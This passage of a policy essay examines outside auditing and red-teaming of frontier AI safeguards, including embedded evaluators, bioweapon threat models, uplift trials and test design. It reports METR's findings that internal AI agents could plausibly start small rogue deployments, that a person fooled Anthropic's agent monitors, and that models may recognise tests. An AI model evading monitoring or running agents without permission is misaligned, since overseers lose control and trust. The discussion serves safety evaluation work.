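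Even a complete and honest report may change nothing because, as SecureBio observes in the same post, developers are not required to act on what auditors find. SecureBio proposes liability protection for developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks identified. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a leading developer's policy blueprint, sees liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the way to attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. The two positions are compatible as long as the protection depends on fixing what the testers found. If testing alone were enough, a developer could ignore bad results and still be protected.

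### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

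The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They rate the audit, not the developer, so a company could get a very bad report at a high level of assurance.

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
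- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risk across the company. Brundage and colleagues set it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 continues in this direction, with fewer assumptions and wider coverage. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- At AAL-4, also out of reach for now, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

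A developer might deceive safeguard testers by giving them a better-protected system than customers get. Volkswagen did something comparable when it manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, a case that McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning to AI developers. Even a red team that does excellent work at AAL-1 has to trust that it attacked the same system customers use.

Audit results can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They propose periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, along with new reviews after major changes and automated checks of the parts that change fastest. They also propose a body, modelled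 on the one that oversees company accountants in the United States, with the power to audit the auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessment is one way to get the access that higher assurance requires. Evaluators typically work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing comparable work. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer can show sensitive material more securely on site than remotely, and that evaluators there can follow up unexpected findings. However, evaluators may see trade secrets unrelated to their task, find improprieties that expose the company to legal trouble, and take up staff time. The paper's proposed remedies include supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and agreeing on contractual waiting periods.

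In METR's first pilot, in March 2026, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues see a fixed-term exercise like this as a starting point and recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive material, and the evaluator would keep editorial control. One named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and the developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, the most serious would also go to a government body.

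The proposal concentrates on how developers use AI internally. Its three priorities are the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents may do, and the models' alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend). A company could adopt the whole proposal without anyone testing whether a member of the public can get help with a weapon. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessment to extend to other areas later.

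### What became of the September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Contracts were harder to agree on because both companies, fearing leaks of trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report.

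Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR also keeps the work separate from the rest of its organisation, so even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, for example, while METR is there by agreement.

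Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. It therefore has the weakest right to publish, although its task is the closest to the misuse described in the earlier sections and its own policy is to issue independent reports. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the current review. METR has published reviews of two other chapters of the August report, on misalignment and on automated research.

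OpenAI's programme followed on November 16, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves METR and three other research organisations, on different terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of those terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
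| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

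OpenAI says the first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None covers jailbreaks by customers. thezvi adds that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and concludes that the programme may satisfy the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise.

The limits on Apollo's conversations with employees are the clearest evidence for that conclusion. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney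 Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said no assessor could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones was harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what it examined. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check the magazine's conclusions but does not change the terms it quotes.

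Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the weeks after the pledge, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues will be slower to raise a problem with an assessor if they believe the dismissed employees, and no access agreement can fully make up for that.

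### A duty to be audited and a duty to have safeguards tested

Suppose a developer's published framework promises that a classifier will screen every biology question and that staff will review its alerts within a day. An auditor can confirm that the classifier was on and that staff met the deadline. The company would pass this audit even if the classifier missed half of all harmful requests, because only a test would reveal that. But a test doesn't show whether safeguards stay on. A red team may fail to get past safeguards that the developer switches off for a large customer the following week. The law can require an audit or a test without requiring both.

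Illinois comes closest to requiring both. Charnock and colleagues quote two provisions of its law SB 315, which applies to large frontier developers. One requires an independent third party to audit each year whether the company complies with the relevant section of the law. The other requires the company to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and "the effectiveness of mitigations". The second provision only requires the company to describe its approach, but a company that promised outside tests of its mitigations might have to show its auditor that they took place.

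The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies that sign the code must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This wording does not specify how much of the evaluators' work must concern safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company manages, assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, a disclosure required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Outsiders can check the company against its published commitments, and the state can fine a company that breaks them. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with a 2026 law that ordered a study of independent verification organisations, to which companies would voluntarily submit their systems in return for a seal of approval.

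Participation is voluntary at the federal level, and the section on releasing models in the executive order of June 2, 2026, contains no instruction to test safeguards. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, companies promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that promise by hiring an auditor without letting anyone attack its safeguards. OpenAI reads the accord more broadly, as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

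SecureBio would go further by requiring independent evaluation of biological capability for any model that the federal government buys or deploys. This would test what a model can do, but testing who can get past its safeguards would need a separate requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The agency responsible would, however, have to be willing to publish its results.

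### Publishing results without publishing the bypass

Readers can misuse a working jailbreak if a report reproduces it, but they can't check a report that says only "we found serious weaknesses", and the developer can call those weaknesses minor. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, offers a compromise. The developer leaves dangerous details out of its public report, shows them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report.

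The rest of the standard is a checklist. It covers the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, which version of the model they used and which safeguards were active. It also covers how human experts performed and what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. These details can change the conclusion people draw from a score. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio used its recommended, harder format, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

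Reed and colleagues checked three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, eight more were met only in part, and seven were not met at all. No report gave a sample question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what would falsify its conclusions. The reports predate the STREAM standard, so these results reflect the companies' existing reporting practices, not their response to it.

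Publishing sample questions can compromise a test. To catch tuning to the test, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. It also puts identifying strings of text in its tests to recognise leaked copies. SecureBio bars companies from training on its tests and gives them only summary statistics, without results for individual tasks. Reed and colleagues think developers can publish one example, with dangerous parts removed, and keep most of the benefit of secrecy.

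STREAM has two limits for anyone judging safeguards. It covers capability benchmarks but not red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps human users, and it grades the reporting rather than the test, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear account of a weak test. Evaluators could still apply its method to jailbreaks by publishing the testers' skill, hours and spending, the deployment configuration and date, the range of requests the jailbreak worked on, and the quality of the answers compared with the unguarded model's. The prompts themselves would go to the developer, through whatever channel it provides for such reports, and to a third party that could reproduce the result and confirm it publicly.

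Readers would then have to trust the third party, so the same questions about payment, scope and editing apply to it. Even if the report omits the prompts, attackers can learn from it that a way past the safeguards exists and roughly how long it took to find. That is a good reason to let the developer repair the failure before the report appears, but not to let it control the date, because an unfinished repair could then keep the finding secret indefinitely.

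## Testing the developer's threat model

Developers design safeguards around a threat model, a stated account of who might misuse a system, what skill and resources they would have, what route they would take and what harm they could cause. If the threat model is wrong about who would misuse the system or how they would reach it, a red team may accurately measure how well the safeguards stop a lesser threat. The evaluation can then give false reassurance even if the evaluator had full access, did honest work and published every result.

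Anthropic overlooked a route around its bioweapon safeguards for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company introduced classifiers against biological misuse in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with a basic technical background. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. A red team attacking the public chatbot during those months could have reported accurate results that did not apply to this route.

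After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the feedback platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, though the search would have missed any misuse that the model did not classify as harmful. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the feedback platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low, and it thinks other such gaps are more likely than it had believed.

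### The parts of a threat model

Breaking a threat model into its assumptions lets an evaluator look for evidence that could disprove each one. An evaluator who considers the threat model only as a whole can do little more than agree or disagree with it.

| Part | The evaluator's question | A finding that would overturn the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has tried this kind of misuse, and who else would gain from the model's help? | Trained specialists work much faster with the unguarded model, but the developer planned only for novices |
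| Resources | How much money, time and outside help could this person get? | Jailbreaks sell for less than the assumed budget |
| Route | Through which accounts, products and partners can anyone reach the model? | Some group of users reaches it without the tested safeguards |
| Step where the model helps | What stops people today, and does the model remove that obstacle? | People in a trial gain most at a step that the test requests don't cover |
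| Existing alternatives | What could the same person do with search engines, textbooks and other models? | Other models already give the same help, or all but a small part of it |
| Harm | How bad would the result be, and how much help would it take? | A few answers are enough, or the harm follows before the developer can react |

If every developer subtracts the help that rivals' models already offer when it assesses its own model, each may find that its model adds little danger while the total danger grows. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers both the absolute risk and the risk that its models add to everyone else's. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) welcomes this choice.

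Records of actual misuse can test several parts of a threat model at once. In a September report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) argues that AI adds more risk by helping people work faster, against more systems and with fewer resources throughout an attack than by developing ways to break into software, which is where many commentators focus. A developer that tested only requests for attack software would therefore have tested too little of the attack.

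The same report includes cases in which scientific researchers used the company's models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. "Develop" could mean anything from early reading to finishing a weapon, so the cases are better evidence of who tries to make these weapons than of who could succeed. They are still evidence against a threat model that includes only novices.

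### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose a developer builds its threat model around the lone novice defined by Clymer and colleagues. The developer expects this person to use the public chat service and to rely on this one model throughout a long project. Its safeguard requirement is the hypothetical one from earlier: at least 200 hours of evasion work to get useful answers to 20 of 100 expert requests. The red team needs 240 hours, so the safeguards pass. (The hours and numbers of answers are invented, and the sums below assume that every answer takes the same effort.)

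An evaluator can accept the 240 hours but replace the novice with a team of four that includes a trained biologist. The biologist already knows most of what the novice would have to ask and needs only five answers. Those take 60 hours, or 15 hours per person if the team can divide the work. The biologist is also better placed to notice when an answer is wrong. However, a capable team could achieve more without the model, so the model may add less. The evaluator can test this by giving specialists the model without its safeguards and measuring how much faster or further they get. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that model can save even experts substantial time, which gives some reason to expect a difference.

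Now suppose the attacker is a lone novice again but spreads the project across several companies' models. If the other models answer 15 of the 20 requests with little resistance, the tested model has to supply only five, and the work falls to 60 hours. Each company's reviewers also see only a fragment of the project. The flaw in the requirement is that it allowed the attacker to use other models but still counted 20 answers from the tested one. A better version would put all 100 requests to the other models first and count only those they leave unanswered. The tested model provides little uplift if the others answer everything, and 60 hours is an underestimate if the remaining requests are the best protected ones.

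The evaluator can also keep the assumption of a lone novice using a single model but suppose that two answers, which take 24 hours to obtain, are enough to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues count a project as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, so their risk estimate would exclude quicker projects. For such a harm, the developer would have to measure the time to the first useful answer and rely less on account bans and more on identity checks and classifiers that act before the answer arrives.

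To answer any of these objections, the developer has to show that the changed assumption is implausible or write another requirement that covers it. The developer can't answer them by giving the same red team more hours.

### What experts expected

Developers can defend their assumptions through expert elicitation, in which specialists give structured judgements about likely attackers, obstacles and harms. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that found that experts' views of the biological threat from AI vary significantly.

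Experts can also share a mistaken view. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial. Subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of novices to complete the main tasks with only the internet and 27% to complete them with AI models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the large advantage the forecasters expected from AI did not appear. Growing cells, however, was easier for novices than the researchers had expected.

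An evaluator can limit the effect of a mistaken expert judgement by asking experts for a separate numerical estimate and reason for each part of the threat model. If a later trial contradicts one judgement, the evaluator can then see which other conclusions depended on it.

### What published biological tests left out

Companies' tests of biological capability should help establish whether a model removes the obstacles that stop people today. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, examined eight companies' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored near the maximum on most of the public question sets. Epoch considered a low score good evidence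 that a model added little risk, but found high scores hard to interpret because question sets nearly always leave out complications of real work.

Epoch could learn little from many of the other tests because companies had published so few details. In one Anthropic trial on acquiring biological weapons, people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, which would be 125%, but had not published the range of possible scores. Some secrecy prevents misuse, but Epoch doubted that companies left out details this harmless for that reason. To Epoch's knowledge, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they ran such tests.

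The tests also barely assessed two physical obstacles that sceptics consider decisive: the hands-on skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Epoch suspected that sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill and noted that many people already have access to laboratories, but it thought only physical trials could properly address the objections.

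Epoch concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But it thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests did not rule out the danger either. Weak evidence can justify a precaution, but a developer that wanted to release the model without safeguards would need much better evidence that there was no danger.

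### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested the hands-on obstacle directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

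The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, compared with five of the 76 without them.

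The models may have helped people get further without finishing. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher success rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

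So few people completed the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials of this kind have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also recommend that researchers claim safety only if a statistical test places the effect within limits chosen in advance.

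The participants' difficulties suggest that people with more training might benefit more. Models often produced incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A trained biologist might catch the errors and get much more out of the same model, so the trial gives a developer no reason to worry less about the skilled team in the example.

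The trial also does not test the second of Epoch's obstacles, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. They separated the tasks and simplified some of them, and participants could not study at home. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation.

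The biggest limitation for an evaluator judging a 2026 model is the age of the systems tested. Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The trial can't show how much newer models help, whether novices have since become better at using them, or what happens when a model comes with specialised biology tools or automated equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Scores on SecureBio's index, which combines several biological tests, have risen clearly over successive generations of models. But nobody can use that rise to predict success rates in the laboratory, because strong test scores in 2025 did not lead to more completed work.

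Results were very different for tasks that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored specialists on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, though the specialists had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the danger could increase as users get better at working with them, even without a new model.

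Zhang and colleagues did not test anyone with only one model, so their study can't show how much an attacker gains by splitting work across several. It does help locate the step where AI makes a difference. The fourfold improvement should worry a developer that considers expert knowledge the main obstacle, while the more reassuring result supports a developer that considers laboratory skill the main obstacle, but only for the models of 2025.

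### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

Anthropic's threat model for chemical and biological weapons separates known weapons from novel ones. The CB-1 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. The Next Web reports that CB-2 used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

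Anthropic treated Claude Mythos Preview as likely to have crossed CB-1 and protected it with classifiers, a bug bounty and controls on who could use it without those classifiers. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that its models may give significant uplift to the actors relevant to novel weapons, which under the old wording of CB-2 would have come close to conceding that they met it. The company concluded that they don't meet the reworded version.

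One argument for the change is that almost any capable model helps scientists to some extent, so a threshold based on help alone may not separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. But a model that could save a skilled team months of work without replacing its leading scientist would stay below the new threshold. An evaluator should ask Anthropic which safeguards apply to such a model and which attackers they are meant to stop.

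Outsiders can check claims about CB-1 more easily than claims about CB-2, because they can recruit people with basic scientific training and measure how much a model helps them. For CB-2, they would need some of the relevant experts, who are rare, a safe task that resembles those experts' work, and an agreed standard for what counts as substituting for them. Outsiders have contributed to some of Anthropic's tests. *SecureBio*, a page from the same third-party summary, lists several automated tests that SecureBio helped to develop, including one on long virology tasks developed with Deloitte and Signature Science. But helping to build a test does not give an organisation a say in how Anthropic interprets the score.

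Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report when thezvi wrote about it. SecureBio later began reviewing the chapter on these weapons.

### METR's reviews and its own risk assessment

An evaluator who starts from the developer's list of threats will mostly check the items on that list. An independent threat model takes more work but can include a route or an actor that the developer missed. METR has done both, mainly on dangers from AI systems acting on their own, so the actor in these threat models is usually the model itself. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

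METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking harmful actions of their own. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It disputed how well Anthropic's tests could detect misbehaviour, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

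METR's objections in May were more serious. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recounts that five employees initially gave higher answers, and that Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. METR warned that such follow-ups could push people towards reassuring answers, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

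METR also found gaps in the threat model. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but AI that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction might still speed up progress enough to be dangerous. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence, since a model might become dangerous in biology first. METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, where it says it lacks expertise.

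METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument, relying instead on its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. The review had little direct effect. Anthropic had reported that none of the surveyed employees believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected the company to correct this and dropped the objection from its updated review. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". Anthropic had the right to veto publication at that time but neither vetoed nor redacted the review.

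METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, began from METR's own questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the group had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information on how the companies used them. METR investigated what AI agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. Its evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that companies had reported privately.

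METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so it intended its reassurance to apply only for a short time.

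One of the report's experiments shows how much the assumed actor matters. In March, a METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring in place of a misbehaving AI model and managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But a person can plan in private, whereas the most advanced models still reasoned about hard tasks in text that monitors could read. METR judged that the monitors would have caught its employee almost immediately if they had also read the employee's notes. The exercise therefore gives much more reason to worry about a human insider than about the models of that time.

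The assessment does not cover members of the public who want help with a weapon. Evaluators of misuse could still use its approach by gathering evidence on ability, intent and opportunity separately, comparing several companies, and repeating the work at regular intervals instead of waiting for the next release.

### Worst-case assumptions and useful systems

Developers can reply that an evaluator can always imagine a more skilled, richer or more patient attacker, and that safeguards built for the worst case would make a model useless to honest scientists. Anthropic describes, for example, how Benchling uses Claude to help researchers organise data and how Biomni uses it to speed up biological analysis. A system that refused everything a skilled attacker might find useful would also refuse to help with much of this work.

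The reply is strongest against an evaluator who combines pessimistic assumptions without asking how often they occur together. Suppose one potential attacker in ten has expert skills, one in ten has plenty of money, one in ten will persist for a year and one in ten has access to a laboratory (invented figures). If these traits were independent, only one attacker in 10,000 would have all four. The traits are probably correlated, since a well-funded group can hire experts and rent equipment, but the evaluator should have to argue for that.

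Considering a severe scenario also doesn't require blocking every request connected with it. Anthropic describes the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 as narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks. SecureBio proposes withholding advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default, which could still allow verified researchers to use them. A developer could keep assuming the attacker is a novice for most requests on its public service. It could set a stricter requirement for the few requests that would most help a skilled team, and let verified researchers make them under closer monitoring.

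It is hard to decide which requests belong in the stricter group. SecureBio expects biological danger to increase gradually, without a single clear line, because harm also depends on materials, equipment and laboratory work. Any boundary will therefore block some legitimate research and allow some requests that help attackers. The evaluator can ask the developer to estimate both kinds of error and explain what new evidence would lead it to move the boundary.

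## Designing a red-team test that counts as evidence

An evaluator can have a red team play the attacker described in the threat model. The result is evidence about that attacker only if the testers are at least as capable as the attacker and face safeguards no stronger than the deployed ones. Evaluators call a design choice conservative if it makes the attack easier in the test than it would be in reality. Safeguards that withstand the attack under such conditions should do at least as well against the real attacker.

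### Requests that follow the route to harm

The test starts from a list of what an attacker would need from the model. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, specialists in the threat write this list. They can't cover every route to harm, so they choose requests from each stage of the attacker's project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need them. Trials like the laboratory study of novices can help set these proportions by showing where people get stuck. If half of an attacker's questions would concern one stage and the list includes only two about it, a developer could leave that stage almost unprotected and still get a good result.

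The people who build the safeguards should not see the test requests, because they could tune the system to them. The testers must see them, but a good list of what a weapon-builder needs to know is itself dangerous. The developer can substitute safer requests if it shows that it trained its safeguards to refuse them as thoroughly as the real ones. If it trained the safeguards more thoroughly on the substitutes, the test would overstate the protection.

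Testers can reword the listed requests and take them in any order. Their goal is to get the information, so they can submit any parts of the model's answers from any number of conversations. Under the earlier hypothetical requirement, where an attacker needs useful answers to 20 of 100 requests, testers would naturally pick the 20 easiest. A real novice would need particular answers at particular times, including some hard ones.

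Letting testers choose their own requests is therefore conservative, but it may make decent safeguards look useless. Clymer and colleagues suggest two more realistic rules. The evaluator can assign requests in the order they would arise in the project, starting testers at different points so that the late stages are tested too. Or the evaluator can score testers by the stage where they did worst, so that someone with 20 answers about planning and none about production gets no credit.

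### Testers who match the attacker

The developer in the example hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and adds bounty participants for variety. Skill at bypassing safeguards is enough if the assumed attacker is a lone novice. If the threat model includes a trained biologist, the red team needs one as well, because a tester who can't recognise a wrong answer doesn't know when to keep trying.

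Testers also need the resources an attacker would have, such as a cash budget, other AI models, research papers and any jailbreaks for sale. They need the information an attacker would have too. If the developer plans to describe its safeguards publicly at launch, testers working before then should get the same description.

Testers' motivation depends mostly on pay. A flat wage pays them the same whatever they find, so the contractors in the example also earn a bonus for raising the estimated risk. Testers should own no shares in the developer, since shareholders gain when the model passes. The bonus must depend on the attacker's whole task, including avoiding an account ban. Otherwise testers would ignore the monitoring, and their results would apply only to an attacker who doesn't mind being caught.

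Clymer and colleagues would also drop contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest from getting bored. This conflicts somewhat with their wish for a varied team, because a tester with unusual ideas may fail for a long time before one of those ideas works.

Even good testers look mainly for what their instructions mention. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods and identifies thirteen ways in which the instructions vary. Some instructions told testers to find any harmful behaviour, while others named a single area such as medicine. Some did not define harm, and others set out detailed criteria for several categories. Testers given general instructions may report no biological failures because they hardly looked for any, so an evaluator should publish the instructions with the result.

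The test also has to last longer than the time in the requirement. If the requirement is 200 hours and every tester stops after 40, the evaluator can report only that nobody succeeded in 40 hours. Adding up different testers' hours doesn't solve this, because ten testers who each spend 20 hours learning the same basics have not done what one person could do in 200. Clymer and colleagues therefore draw a separate curve for each tester, showing how many requests that tester had fulfilled after each hour. They would let testers continue for months, including after release.

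The number of attempts matters for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers get a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working (an invented figure), the model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time, but a series of 100 only about 37% of the time.

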